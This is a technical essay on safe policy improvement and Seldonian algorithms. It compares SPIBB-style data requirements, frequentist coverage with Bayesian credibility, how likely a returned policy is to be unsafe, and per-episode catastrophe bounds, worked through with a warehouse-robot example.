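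In their experiments, they chose a practical threshold for the original algorithm, calculated the resulting ζ, and found the lower threshold that gives the same ζ under the new bounds. The beta version began to improve the grid policy with about half as much data. The worst runs were still a fair test of safety, but at practical thresholds this ζ was too large to rule out any possible loss. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of a lower threshold more than that of a stronger guarantee.

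Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, avoid modelling every next state in their guarantee. Their algorithm recommends an action only if the data contain at least N∧ records of it and its average return was at least as high as the average for that state. Everywhere else it defers to whoever made the decisions before, so it doesn't need to know the old policy's probabilities. The possible loss is at most

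(V_max / (1−γ)) × √( ln(C/δ) / N∧ )

where C is the number of pairs with at least N∧ records. In the same example, even if all 100 pairs qualify, the requirement is about 300,000 records per pair.

| Guarantee | Records needed per pair |
|---|---|
| Laroche and colleagues | 33 million |
| Wienhöft and colleagues, yes-or-no steps | 18 million |
| Wienhöft and colleagues, beta distribution | 13 million |
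| Sharma and colleagues | 0.3 million |

Sharma and colleagues emphasise that their bound depends on C instead of the total number of states and actions. In this example, that lowers the requirement only slightly, because C is inside a logarithm. If only 10 pairs qualified, the requirement would still be about 210,000. Most of the reduction comes from a constant that is 32 times smaller. With N∧ = 10, the formula would still allow a loss of about 17, which is meaningless for returns between 0 and 1.

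Another experiment applied a version for continuous states to hospital records of patients with low blood pressure in intensive care. With N∧ = 50, it followed the doctors' existing policy in more than 95% of cases. It was the only method tested that had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. This was an off-policy estimate, so nobody has observed the improvement in patients. A short list of recommended changes is practical because a doctor can review each one.

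In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) reduce the data needed in another way, by letting pairs share records. If a floor is equally slippery everywhere, a slip in one cell is also evidence about the others. The user has to know which pairs have the same probabilities, but not what those probabilities are. In the best case, if all 100 pairs in the example followed one pattern, they could share the 13 million records, or about 130,000 per pair.

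They also remove actions that can't be optimal before looking at any data. If the best possible result of one action is worse than the worst possible result of another, the algorithm can ignore the first. Sharing records reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100 on the grid and in a version of rock-paper-scissors with a biased opponent. Removing actions also reduced the data needed by about a factor of 100, but only in two of the five test problems.

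The drawback of sharing is that one wrong estimate affects many pairs at once. In three of the problems, some runs produced policies worse than the baseline, and the drops were larger with sharing than without it. Engelen and colleagues point out that every loss was within the permitted ζ. However, ζ was about 2,900 in one of these problems, a simulated taxi. In rock-paper-scissors, it was 41 with N∧ = 200 and 19 with N∧ = 1,000. Raising N∧ also made the losses smaller, and sharing still reduced the amount of data needed.

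## Is 1−δ a long-run frequency or a degree of belief?

The confidence level 1−δ is a long-run frequency. The Seldonian constraint and the SPIBB theorem both limit how often an algorithm would fail if its data were redrawn many times in the same environment. A degree of belief that a particular policy is safe is a different quantity, and calculating it requires a prior distribution over possible environments.

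### Coverage and credibility

Write μ for the true expected cost of a policy chosen in advance, and U(D) for the upper bound that a safety test computes from the logs D. The coverage of the bound is the probability that it is correct over repeated draws of the logs:

coverage = Pr_D( μ ≤ U(D) | environment )

The environment and μ are fixed here, and the bound varies with the logs. A valid 95% bound has at least 95% coverage in every environment its assumptions allow.

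Credibility is the probability that a claim is true, given the one set of logs d that the company really has:

credibility = Pr( μ ≤ c | D = d )

The Bayesian calculation holds the logs fixed and treats μ, the true expected cost, as uncertain. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over μ that describes what the company believed before it saw the logs. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each value of μ by the probability of seeing d if that value were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The new distribution is the posterior.

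Two companies with the same logs and the same safety test get the same bound. If their priors differ, they get different credibilities.

### 1,000 shifts without an injury

Suppose the warehouse company has run the candidate policy itself for 1,000 shifts with no injuries, and c is 0.001. The exact 95% upper bound on the injury rate is 0.0030, which exceeds c, so the algorithm returns No Solution Found. A policy with an injury rate of 0.001 would produce no injuries in 1,000 shifts 37% of the time, so the absence of injuries is only weak evidence that the rate is below c.

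The probability that the policy is safe depends on the prior. It is 63% under a uniform prior, which makes every injury rate between 0 and 1 equally plausible, and 95% under a Beta(1, 2000) prior, which is concentrated on low rates and has a mean of about 0.0005.

| Method | Result after 1,000 injury-free shifts | Injury-free shifts needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test | upper bound of 0.0030 | 2,995 |
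| Uniform prior | credibility of 63% | 2,994 |
| Beta(1, 2000) prior | credibility of 95% | 995 |

The Beta(1, 2000) prior matches the belief of someone who started with a uniform prior and then watched 1,999 injury-free shifts. It may be reasonable if the company has such records from a nearly identical robot. Without them, two thirds of the evidence comes only from the prior.

The uniform prior isn't neutral either. Before any data, it gives the policy only a 0.1% chance of meeting the threshold, while the Beta(1, 2000) prior gives it an 86% chance.

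Now suppose the company's rule is to return the policy if its credibility under the Beta(1, 2000) prior is at least 95%. A single injury in the 1,000 shifts would lower the credibility to 80%, so the rule returns the policy only if there were no injuries. How often 1,000 shifts pass without an injury depends on the true injury rate.

| True injury rate | Data sets in which the rule returns the policy |
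|---|---|
| 0.0005 (safe) | 61% |
| just above 0.001 (unsafe) | 37% |
| 0.002 (unsafe) | 13.5% |
| 0.003 (unsafe) | 5% |

If the true rate is 0.002, the rule certifies an unsafe policy 13.5% of the time, nearly three times what δ = 0.05 permits. The company calculated its 95% correctly, but that figure is an average over environments, weighted by a prior that gives little weight to rates as high as 0.002. The Seldonian constraint has to hold in each environment separately, including those the company considers unlikely.

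### Two formulations that Thomas and colleagues rejected

The *Science* supplement objects to requiring that a given policy be safe with probability 1−δ on the grounds that this probability can only be 0 or 1. That is correct if probability means frequency, but a degree of belief that the policy is safe can take any value between 0 and 1 when the environment is unknown.

Thomas and colleagues therefore turn to belief, and consider choosing the best solution θ among those that satisfy

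B(θ ∈ S | D) ≥ 1 − δ

S is the set of safe solutions, and B is a measure of belief based on the data. One of Thomas and colleagues' two objections is that the set of permitted solutions now depends on the data and so is random, whereas a designer's goals are not. This isn't a strong objection, because the rule for admitting solutions stays the same whatever the data are. Whether a candidate passes an ordinary safety test also depends on the data.

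Their other objection is that repeated testing can raise the failure rate to min(1, δ|Θ|) when there are |Θ| solutions. Suppose the company has 20 candidate policies, all with injury rates just above 0.001, and runs each one for its own 2,995 shifts. Each policy has about a 5% chance of recording no injuries and so passing a 95% test. If the records are independent, at least one unsafe policy passes in 64% of cases. If no two policies could pass together, the figure would be 100%, which is the limit in the formula.

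How far this argument reaches depends on what B is. The published supplement refers to "either definition" of B "proposed above", but it doesn't contain the definitions. They appear in the 2017 version, where Thomas and colleagues suggest

B = Pr(D | θ ∈ S) or B = 1 − Pr(D | θ ∉ S)

Both are based on likelihoods, the probability of the data if the policy is safe or unsafe, whereas a posterior is the probability that the policy is safe given the data. The δ|Θ| argument also covers measures of belief built from concentration inequalities such as Hoeffding's. None of these uses a prior, so the argument shows that testing many policies separately at 95% is unsafe but doesn't settle what happens with a posterior.

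### Does selection spoil a posterior?

A Bayesian can reply that, under a correct prior, choosing a policy by looking at the data does no harm. For any algorithm a and any logs d,

Pr( a(D) ∈ S | D = d ) = Pr( a(d) ∈ S | D = d )

Once the logs are fixed, so is the algorithm's choice. If every policy it might choose has at least a 95% posterior probability of being safe, then the one it chooses does too, so the company doesn't need to split its data or use a union bound.

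For example, suppose each of 20 candidate policies is independently equally likely to be good, with an injury rate of 0.0001 per shift, or bad, with a rate of 0.002. The company runs each one for 2,000 shifts. A good policy has an 82% chance of a clean record, meaning no injuries, and a bad one has a 1.8% chance. A policy with a clean record is therefore 98% likely to be good, even if the company picks its favourite from all those with clean records.

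Thomas and colleagues count failures differently. In a warehouse where all 20 candidates are bad, at least one of them gets a clean record in 31% of data sets, and the company then returns a bad policy. The Bayesian calculation includes such warehouses, but under the prior they make up only about one in a million. Both calculations are correct, because the 31% is for one unlucky environment and the 98% is for an environment drawn from the prior.

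The reply depends on the prior being right. If only one candidate in ten is good, a clean record makes a policy 83% likely to be good, but the company's calculation still gives 98%. If all the candidates are bad, searching more widely makes the company more likely to find one with a clean record. With 200 bad candidates, this happens 97% of the time, and each time the company reports a credibility of 98%.

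About 196 of those 200 candidates would have at least one injury on record, compared with the 116 that the company's prior predicts. With a more flexible prior that treated the share of good policies as unknown, the company could have learned from these failures that good policies are rare. But it would still need a prior for that share, and its posterior could still be wrong.

### Is SPIBB's guarantee Bayesian?

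Laroche and colleagues begin their paper with the percentile criterion, which comes from Delage and Mannor's *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010). A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an environment with states, actions and rewards. Its parameters usually come from data, so a policy's real performance can differ greatly from what its designer expected. In an earlier version, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, Delage and Mannor describe the criterion as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views of the uncertain parameters.

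Adapted to safe policy improvement, the criterion is to choose the policy π with the highest expected return, averaged over the posterior, among those that satisfy

Pr( J_M(π) ≥ J_M(baseline) − ζ | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

M is a possible environment drawn from the posterior, and J_M(π) is the policy's expected return in it. The data are fixed and the environment varies, so this 1−δ is a credibility. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes the criterion as aversion to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from chance in each episode. Laroche and colleagues also say that importance sampling methods provide frequentist bounds, while SPIBB provides Bayesian ones.

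The proof doesn't support this description. Laroche and colleagues replace the posterior with a set of environments close to the estimated model. To decide how large the set must be, they rely on an argument by Petrik and colleagues, which runs as follows:

1. Take the true environment as fixed. For one state-action pair with N records, let P* be the true distribution over next states and P̂ the estimated one.

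2. Apply a concentration inequality. The probability that P̂ differs from P* by ε or more, measured as the sum of the absolute differences, is at most (2^|X| − 2) × exp(−Nε²/2).

3. Choose ε for each pair so that this probability is at most δ/(|X||A|).

4. Add up the probabilities for all |X||A| pairs. The total is at most δ, so the set contains the true environment with probability at least 1−δ.

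None of these steps uses a prior. The true environment is fixed, and only the data vary. SPIBB applies the argument to the pairs with enough records and also allows for errors in the estimated rewards. Its theorem compares the two policies in the true environment. The theorem therefore supports the coverage reading, and 1−δ is the share of data sets for which the comparison holds.

Simão and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote SPIBB, later wrote the safety criterion in a form that matches the proof. They require Pr( J(π) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ in the true environment, with no posterior.

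The two readings are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same optimisation. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses past observations to build a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability 1−β, then finds the policy with the best worst-case performance in that region. A Bayesian could run the same optimisation over a region that holds 1−β of the posterior, so the meaning of the probability depends on how the region was built.

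A coverage theorem limits beliefs on average. If the failure rate is at most 5% in every environment, it is also at most 5% when averaged over any prior. So under that prior, there is at most a 10% chance of getting a data set for which the posterior probability of failure is 50% or more. The user can't tell from the theorem whether their own data set is one of these.

A truly Bayesian version could draw conclusions from far fewer records. In the earlier junction example, all four recorded trips through the long aisle succeeded. If the estimate for the short aisle is accurate, the long aisle is better when its true success rate is above 80%. Under a uniform prior, the four successes give a 67% probability that it is. In a warehouse with 25 states, the concentration inequality would still allow any success rate from 0 to 1. The Bayesian answer is more informative, but with four records it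 depends heavily on the prior.

### Belief in the importance sampling papers

Thomas and colleagues, whose bounds Laroche and colleagues call frequentist, use both interpretations in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. They define a safe algorithm by how often it proposes a bad policy, which is a frequency, but treat the safety of a single policy as a matter of belief.

This belief is trust in a bound that is usually correct. It isn't a posterior, because the paper contains no prior. For the 1,000 injury-free shifts, the policy would pass an exact test at a confidence level of at most 63%, even if the company has good reasons from elsewhere to think the policy is safe.

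Thomas and colleagues also write that, when several policies count as safe, the algorithm should return the one with the best predicted performance. Taken literally, this is the belief-based formulation they rejected in 2019. Their 2015 algorithm avoids the problem by testing only one candidate. Theocharous and colleagues repeated both passages in 2020, after the supplement had appeared.

In the 2017 version of the *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues explain the relationship better. An algorithm can use data to form beliefs about a solution, but the guarantee is about how often the algorithm returns a bad one.

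### When do the two agree?

With enough data, the choice between coverage and credibility makes little difference. Suppose the company has 100,000 shifts under the candidate, with 80 injuries. The exact 95% upper bound on the injury rate is 0.00096. The posterior's 95% upper limit is also 0.00096 under the uniform prior, and 0.00094 under the Beta(1, 2000) prior. After 1,000 injury-free shifts, the three limits were 0.0030, 0.0030 and 0.0010.

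The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives general conditions for this agreement. The model must have a limited number of parameters, and the outcome probabilities must vary smoothly with them. The prior must give some weight to values near the truth, and the truth must not lie at the edge of the possible range. As data accumulate, the posterior then approaches a normal distribution centred on the usual estimate, and its intervals approach the usual confidence intervals.

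A large number of shifts isn't enough if the logs contain little data on the action that matters. In the reversing example, the candidate would reverse without checking on one shift in ten. If the logs contain no case of unchecked reversing, the posterior for how dangerous it is equals the prior. Under a uniform prior for the probability that unchecked reversing injures someone, the candidate has at most a 1% chance of meeting c = 0.001, so the company would reject it. Under a prior that treats unchecked reversing as almost certainly harmless, the company could accept the candidate without any evidence. SPIBB with N∧ = 10 is also far from the conditions for agreement, because it estimates many probabilities from a few records each.

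### The regulator and the operator

A regulator who approves robots for many companies has good reason to ask for coverage. Companies benefit from optimistic priors, and the regulator may have no way to check them. If the regulator accepted the Beta(1, 2000) prior from 1,000 companies whose policies all had a true injury rate of 0.002, it would approve about 135 unsafe policies after 1,000 shifts each. With an exact 95% test, it would approve none of them after 1,000 shifts each, and at most about 50 with any amount of data.

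An operator with one data set has to decide whether to run one policy in one warehouse. Coverage describes how the test performs over data sets the operator will never see, and it leaves out relevant knowledge from outside the logs, such as the record of a similar robot. Credibility applies directly to the operator's decision, provided the operator can defend the prior.

The operator can also check a Bayesian rule by calculating how often it would certify a policy at various unsafe injury rates, as in the table above. To keep that frequency at or below 5% for every unsafe rate, the operator must require a clean record of at least 2,995 shifts, whatever the prior.

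## If the algorithm returns a policy, how likely is that policy to be unsafe?

The probability can be much higher than δ. The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe policy across all its runs, including those that end in No Solution Found (NSF). If an algorithm with δ = 0.05 returns a policy in one run out of ten, half of the returned policies can be unsafe without breaking the guarantee.

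### From all runs to the returned policies

Because Thomas and colleagues count NSF as safe, a run fails only if the algorithm returns a policy and that policy is unsafe. The Seldonian constraint is therefore equivalent to

Pr(returned and unsafe) ≤ δ

Dividing by the return rate, Pr(returned), gives the probability for returned policies alone:

Pr(unsafe | returned) = Pr(returned and unsafe) / Pr(returned) ≤ δ / Pr(returned)

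If the algorithm always returns a policy, the probability that a returned policy is unsafe is at most δ. If the return rate is δ or lower, the upper limit on this probability is 1 or more, which is uninformative.

Formal descriptions of the guarantee are usually correct on this point. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* and the UMass tutorial *Seldonian Algorithms* both define it as a limit on the probability that the algorithm returns an unsafe solution, not on the probability that a solution is unsafe given that it was returned.

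In their proof for language models, Chittepu and colleagues first bound the probability that a model is unsafe and passes the test, which is enough to prove the theorem. But they then conclude that the candidate is safe with probability at least 1−δ, which doesn't follow. If every candidate were unsafe, the test would still reject at least 95% of them at δ = 0.05, but the probability that a candidate is safe would be zero.

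### A hundred new policies

Suppose 1,000 companies run the algorithm on their warehouse logs with δ = 0.05, and only 100 of them receive a new policy. The guarantee allows 5% of all 1,000 runs to fail, so this outcome is consistent with it:

- 900 companies get NSF and keep the existing policy.

- 50 companies get a safe new policy.

- 50 companies get an unsafe new policy.

A company with a new policy might think that the risk of its being unsafe is 5%, but here it is 50%.

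The limit is slightly lower for an algorithm that tests a single candidate on separate data. Its test passes at most 5% of unsafe candidates, so 50 unsafe policies would require all 1,000 candidates to be unsafe, leaving no safe ones to make up the other 50. The worst mix is about 947 unsafe candidates, of which 47 pass, and 53 safe candidates, which all pass. Branko Sorić derived this limit in 1989 for statistical "discoveries" in research.

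### Bad candidates and weak tests

Two more quantities are needed to calculate the actual share of unsafe policies. Let p be the share of candidates that are unsafe, and let the test's power be the probability that a safe candidate passes. If unsafe candidates pass with probability δ, the highest rate that a valid test allows, then

Pr(unsafe | returned) = pδ / (pδ + (1−p) × power)

With p = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and a power of 0.1, 500 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe, and 25 of those pass. The other 500 are safe, and 50 of those pass. The algorithm returns 75 policies, and one in three is unsafe, even though its overall failure rate is only 2.5%, half the limit of δ.

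The result varies widely with p and the power:

| Share of candidates that are unsafe | Unsafe share of returned policies, power 0.1 | Unsafe share of returned policies, power 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 33% | 6% |
| 90% | 82% | 36% |

A power of 0.1 is plausible. In the earlier example, a robot with an injury rate of 0.0008 had only a 9% chance of completing the 3,000 injury-free shifts it needed to pass.

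The formula assumes that unsafe candidates pass as often as the test allows, which is true only if they barely exceed the threshold. Suppose half the candidates have an injury rate of 0.0008 and the other half have a rate just above 0.001. About 35% of the policies that pass the 3,000-shift test are then unsafe. If the unsafe half instead have a rate of 0.002, only 0.25% of them pass, and the unsafe share of passing policies falls to about 3%. With a valid test, the unsafe policies that pass tend to be the less dangerous ones.

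### Predictive value and false discoveries

Doctors face the same problem with screening tests. A test's positive predictive value is the share of its positive results that are correct. In 1966, Thomas Vecchio showed that this value depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. For a policy improvement algorithm, the equivalent is the share of returned policies that are safe.

John Ioannidis applied this calculation to published research in his 2005 paper *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. He argued that a 5% significance level doesn't limit false findings to 5% of published findings, especially in fields with small studies and few true hypotheses. The significance level corresponds to δ, and a published finding corresponds to a returned policy.

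In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the positives from a group of tests. They counted the share as zero when a group has no positives, much as the Seldonian framework counts NSF as safe. They also considered averaging over only the groups with at least one positive, but no procedure could control that rate. If none of the effects exist, every positive is false, so the rate is 100% however strict the tests are.

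### Why is there no universal number?

In an environment where every candidate is unsafe, every returned policy is unsafe, even at δ = 0.0001. So the only upper bound on Pr(unsafe | returned) that holds in every environment is 100%. A tighter bound requires information about p or the return rate, and both depend on the environment. Someone could use a prior for p, but the answer would then depend on the prior.

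One of Thomas and colleagues' additional insulin experiments came close to this extreme. They required that a new policy not increase the time a simulated patient spent with high blood sugar. The algorithm could choose among 27 alternatives, each of which either broke this constraint or lowered the expected return. The algorithm returned NSF in every trial. If it had returned a policy that raised the expected return, that policy would certainly have been unsafe.

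The method that selects candidates also affects p. Thomas and colleagues' t-test algorithm for regression doubles the expected margin of the safety test during its search, which steers it away from borderline candidates. Chittepu and colleagues' search uses four times the usual margin for the current batch of data plus twice the margin for the final test. Both precautions should lower p, but neither bounds it.

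A flexible search can raise p. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a tutorial for a software library that runs these algorithms, chooses a range for two settings of an insulin calculator. When the search could use a range of any size, it shrank the range until only a few recorded days fell inside, so the estimates depended on very little data. A penalty for small ranges didn't fully solve the problem. The tutorial's final version fixes the range's area at one third of the original.

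### Why count NSF as a success?

The unconditional guarantee limits the total harm from introducing the algorithm. If 1,000 companies use it, the expected number that switch to an unsafe policy is at most 50, whatever the share p of unsafe candidates. Someone deciding whether to release the algorithm needs this bound.

The conditional probability also depends on what counts as returning a policy. Suppose the programmers replace the message "No Solution Found" with a copy of the existing policy, which is safe by convention. The return rate rises to 100%, and the unsafe share of returned policies in the fleet falls from 50% to 5%, although every robot behaves as before. SPIBB likewise always returns a policy, copying the baseline where data are scarce.

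The conditional probability is therefore a poor target for an algorithm's designer, but it still matters to a company with a new policy. That company knows its policy has changed, so the 900 companies that kept theirs are no longer a relevant comparison. It needs to know how likely a policy is to be unsafe given that it differs from the baseline.

### What the *Science* experiments show

Thomas and colleagues used separate graphs to show how often their algorithms returned a solution and how often they broke the constraint. A reader has to divide the second number by the first to find the share of returned solutions that were unsafe.

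Thomas and colleagues tested classifiers that predicted whether Brazilian students would have a grade average of at least 3.0, using five definitions of fairness. In each trial, they trained a classifier on a random sample of students and measured its fairness on a larger sample of the others. The failure rate stayed below 5%, or at most 12 failures in the 250 trials at each training set size.

How much we can infer from this about returned classifiers depends on how many there were. The table's middle column shows the highest share of returned classifiers that could be unfair with a failure rate below 5%. The last column shows the 95% upper bound on that share if none of the classifiers returned in the trials were unfair, treating the trials as independent.

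| Classifiers returned in 250 trials | Highest unfair share with 12 failures | 95% upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 125 | 10% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 24% | 6% |
| 25 | 48% | 11% |
| 12 | 100% | 22% |

A low failure rate is therefore good evidence about returned classifiers only where the return rate is high. At small training set sizes, an algorithm can have no failures only because it returns nothing. Ordinary algorithms return a classifier in every trial, so their failure rates already apply to returned classifiers. Comparing the two by failure rate alone counts every NSF as a success for the Seldonian algorithms.

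The regression version of the grade experiment returned a solution in all 43,303 runs. Each run left out one student and trained on all the others, so the training sets were almost identical, and the results are closer to one successful run than to 43,303 independent ones.

The insulin experiment ran 200 trials with each amount of data, from 5 days to a year, and none failed. Once the algorithm had about five months of data, it changed the policy in every trial, so all 200 returned policies were safe. For this simulated patient, that gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on the share of returned policies that are unsafe. With about one month of data, the algorithm was only beginning to return policies. If it returned 20 policies in 200 trials and none were unsafe, the upper bound would be 14%.

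The standard algorithm in the same experiment gives a rough idea of p, because it is nearly the same method without the safety constraint. With about 75 days of data, at least 95% of its policies were safe. If 5% of candidates are unsafe and the test has a power of 0.5, only about 0.5% of returned policies would be unsafe. The estimate is rough because the Seldonian algorithm tests all 27 alternatives and can return its second choice if the first one fails. Still, it suggests that returned policies were safe at this stage partly because most proposed changes were safe anyway.

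The main results also relied on an approximate model of the patient to make the estimates more stable. Thomas and colleagues report that without this model the algorithm did return some unsafe policies, although the failure rate was still well below 5%. A failure rate of 1% would mean that one returned policy in a hundred was unsafe if the algorithm returned a policy in every trial, but one in five if it returned a policy in only 5% of trials.

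*Plotting*, a UMass tutorial on running such experiments, raises the same question. It ran 1,000 trials at each data size with a limit of 10% for each constraint. The highest failure rate was 0.5%, or five trials. The share of trials that returned a solution rose with more data before levelling off around 80%. If the five failures occurred when 80% of trials returned a solution, about 0.6% of the returned solutions (5 of 800) were unsafe. If only 5% of trials had returned one, the unsafe share would have been 10% (5 of 50).

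### More data or a smaller δ?

A returned policy is unsafe with probability at most δ / Pr(returned). Lowering δ reduces this limit only if the return rate falls by a smaller proportion than δ does. When the test has little power, the two fall by nearly the same proportion, so the limit barely changes.

The table shows the effect of a stricter test or more test data in the earlier case, where p = 0.5 and the power is 0.1. The calculations assume that the estimates are normally distributed, unsafe candidates are only just above the threshold, and all safe candidates are equally good.

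| δ | Test data | Candidates returned | Returned policies that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | original amount | 7.5% | 33% |
| 0.005 | original amount | 0.9% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 10 times as much | 18% | 14% |
| 0.005 | 10 times as much | 4% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 100 times as much | 51% | 5% |
| 0.005 | 100 times as much | 43% | 0.6% |

Without more data, making δ ten times smaller barely lowers the probability that a returned policy is unsafe, because it reduces the pass rates of safe and unsafe policies by almost the same factor. With more data, the test distinguishes safe policies from unsafe ones more reliably, so a smaller δ lowers that probability much more.

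These figures assume that the candidates stay the same as the data increase. A real search may use extra data to find policies closer to the threshold. In the UMass tutorial, solutions moved towards the lower limit on prediction error as the data grew, because the objective rewarded lower error. This could help explain why the return rate stopped at about 80%. Candidates near a threshold are hard to classify even with a lot of data, although any violations are usually small.

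### Reporting the return rate

Researchers can make their results easier to interpret by reporting the unsafe share of returned policies along with the return rate. This takes little extra work because the Seldonian Toolkit already records whether each trial's solution passed the safety test and whether it was actually unsafe. Its documentation defines the failure rate as the probability that a solution is unsafe "despite" passing, which could mean the share of all trials that return an unsafe solution or the share of returned solutions that are unsafe. Reporting both would remove the ambiguity.

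A company with one data set can't observe a return rate, because its algorithm has run only once. It can resample its logs and rerun the algorithm many times, but this only approximates what would happen with new logs. Resampling also doesn't show which returned policies are unsafe, because the company doesn't know their true injury rates.

### Corrections for a whole fleet

A regulator who sees the results from all 1,000 companies has more options. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure works as follows:

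1. For each company, find the smallest δ at which its candidate would still pass.

2. Sort these values from smallest to largest.

3. To keep the false discovery rate at or below 5%, find the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/1,000.

4. Approve the first k candidates.

Approving 100 policies would require 100 candidates that pass at δ = 0.005. If the tests are independent, the expected unsafe share of approved policies is at most 5%, counting the share as zero when the regulator approves none. The procedure doesn't require knowing p, but it can't compensate for weak tests. With p = 0.5 and a power of 0.1, it would usually approve no policies.

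Selective inference methods correct confidence bounds for the choice of which ones to report. In 2005, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proposed a simple version for confidence intervals. If 100 of 1,000 candidates pass, the regulator replaces each of their 95% bounds with a 99.5% bound, because 5% × 100/1,000 is 0.5%. On average, at most 5% of the reported bounds are then wrong.

Some of these wider bounds will be above the threshold. For example, a company that passed the original test at 0.001 with 3,000 injury-free shifts would get a corrected upper bound of about 0.0018. The corrected bound is a more reliable estimate of how dangerous the policy could be, but it doesn't show that the policy is safe. If the regulator then withdrew every policy with a bound above 0.001, the remaining policies would be a new selection and need a new correction.

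A single company can apply a similar correction by conditioning on its policy having passed the safety test. A policy exactly at the threshold passes a 5% test one time in twenty. For only 5% of those passes to also meet a stricter test, the stricter test must use 5% of 5%, or δ = 0.0025. This requires about twice as many injury-free shifts, roughly 6,000 instead of 3,000. The correction still doesn't give the probability that the company's policy is unsafe, which depends on how many of the algorithm's candidates were unsafe.

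## How likely is a catastrophe in a single episode?

If the baseline policy's probability of catastrophe is at most c per episode, the probability of a catastrophe in the next episode is at most δ + (1−δ)c. For the warehouse robot, this bound is about 5.1%, nearly all of it from δ. The bound is valid for a single episode but is a poor guide to the risk over many episodes.

### Adding the two kinds of chance

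As before, an episode's cost is 1 if it ends in catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so a policy's expected cost is its probability of catastrophe per episode. In the warehouse, the catastrophe is an injury during a shift, c is 0.001 and δ is 0.05.

Take a company that hasn't collected its logs yet. To bound the probability of an injury on the first shift after the algorithm has run, write u for the probability that the algorithm returns an unsafe policy:

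1. With probability u, the new policy is unsafe, and the probability of an injury could be as high as 1.

2. With probability 1−u, the policy is safe, and the probability of an injury is at most c.

3. The total is at most u + (1−u)c. This rises with u, and u is at most δ, so

Pr(catastrophe in the next episode) ≤ δ + (1−δ)c

The robot's numbers give 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095.

The Seldonian constraint alone doesn't guarantee a lower risk. An algorithm could roll a twenty-sided die and, on a 1, return a policy that injures someone on every shift. On any other roll, it would return a policy exactly at the threshold. This algorithm satisfies the constraint, and its risk of an injury on the first shift is exactly 0.05095.

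### When the baseline stays in place

No Solution Found (NSF) counts as safe even if the baseline is dangerous. Write b for the baseline's probability of catastrophe per episode. If b is larger than c, it has to replace c:

Pr(catastrophe in the next episode) ≤ δ + (1−δ) × max(b, c)

In the earlier importance sampling example, the existing policy injured someone on 24 of 10,000 shifts, so b = 0.0024. Using this value raises the bound only from 0.051 to 0.052, because δ is much larger than either risk. If δ were 0.001, the same correction would raise the bound from 0.0020 to 0.0034.

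We can calculate a tighter bound if we know how often each outcome occurs. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, 40 got an unsafe policy, 360 got a safe one and 600 kept the baseline. The risk is then at most 0.04 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.001 + 0.6 × 0.0024, or about 0.042.

### Getting down to 0.002

Making the robot's threshold c stricter hardly helps, since even c = 0 would leave a bound of 0.05. To reach 0.002 with c = 0.001 and a baseline no riskier than that, the company has to lower δ to about 0.001. An exact test then needs about 6,900 injury-free shifts under the candidate instead of 3,000. A robot with a true injury rate of 0.0001 would complete 6,900 shifts without an injury 50% of the time, compared with 74% for 3,000. Setting δ = 0.0002 and c = 0.0018 gives the same total with only about 4,700 injury-free shifts.

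At this level, doubts about the assumptions matter more than δ. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, built up from smaller claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that even 95% confidence in the main claim may be too little for a high-risk system. One method it considers adds up the doubts about the supporting claims. Suppose the company has a 1% doubt that the warehouse will stay the same and another 1% doubt that its records include every injury. Those doubts add 0.02, which takes the total from 0.002 to about 0.022. (They are degrees of belief, so the new total is one too.)

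Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem when they licensed Britain's Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how experts couldn't agree that the software in the main protection system would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. The regulators settled on a figure of one in 1,000, but it wasn't clear how confident anyone was in it, or what to do about the remaining doubt.

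Bishop and colleagues examine an informal solution, in which an engineer who is 99% confident that a failure rate is below one in 100,000 claims only one in 1,000 and treats that as certain. By the formula above, this confidence supports a claim of only about one in 100, and the engineer would need about 99.9% confidence to claim one in 1,000. They call this kind of conservatism "very unforgiving", at least until there is extensive evidence of failure-free operation.

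### Costs other than 0 and 1

Suppose the company measures cost in dollars and calls a policy safe if it costs at most $100 per shift on average. If the cost is never negative, Markov's inequality says that the probability of it reaching k is at most its average divided by k. Under a safe policy, the probability of an accident costing $1 million or more is therefore at most 1 in 10,000 per shift, and the probability of one costing $100,000 or more is at most 1 in 1,000. The bound for the next episode becomes δ + (1−δ)c/k, where c is the limit on average cost. This bound depends on k, so the company has to decide what size of cost counts as catastrophic.

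The inequality fails if costs can be negative, and the harmfulness scores of Chittepu and colleagues can be. Unless the lowest possible score is known, very low scores on most replies could offset very high scores on a few.

An average can also combine harms of different severity. In the insulin experiment, Thomas and colleagues used a penalty that grows with the square of how far blood glucose falls below 108 mg/dL. One hour at 54 mg/dL therefore counts about as much as two hours at 70 mg/dL, their threshold for hypoglycaemia.

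### One bad policy, many shifts

At a risk of 5.1% per shift, the company should expect about 51 injuries in 1,000 shifts. If the shifts were independent, the total would almost always be between 37 and 65.

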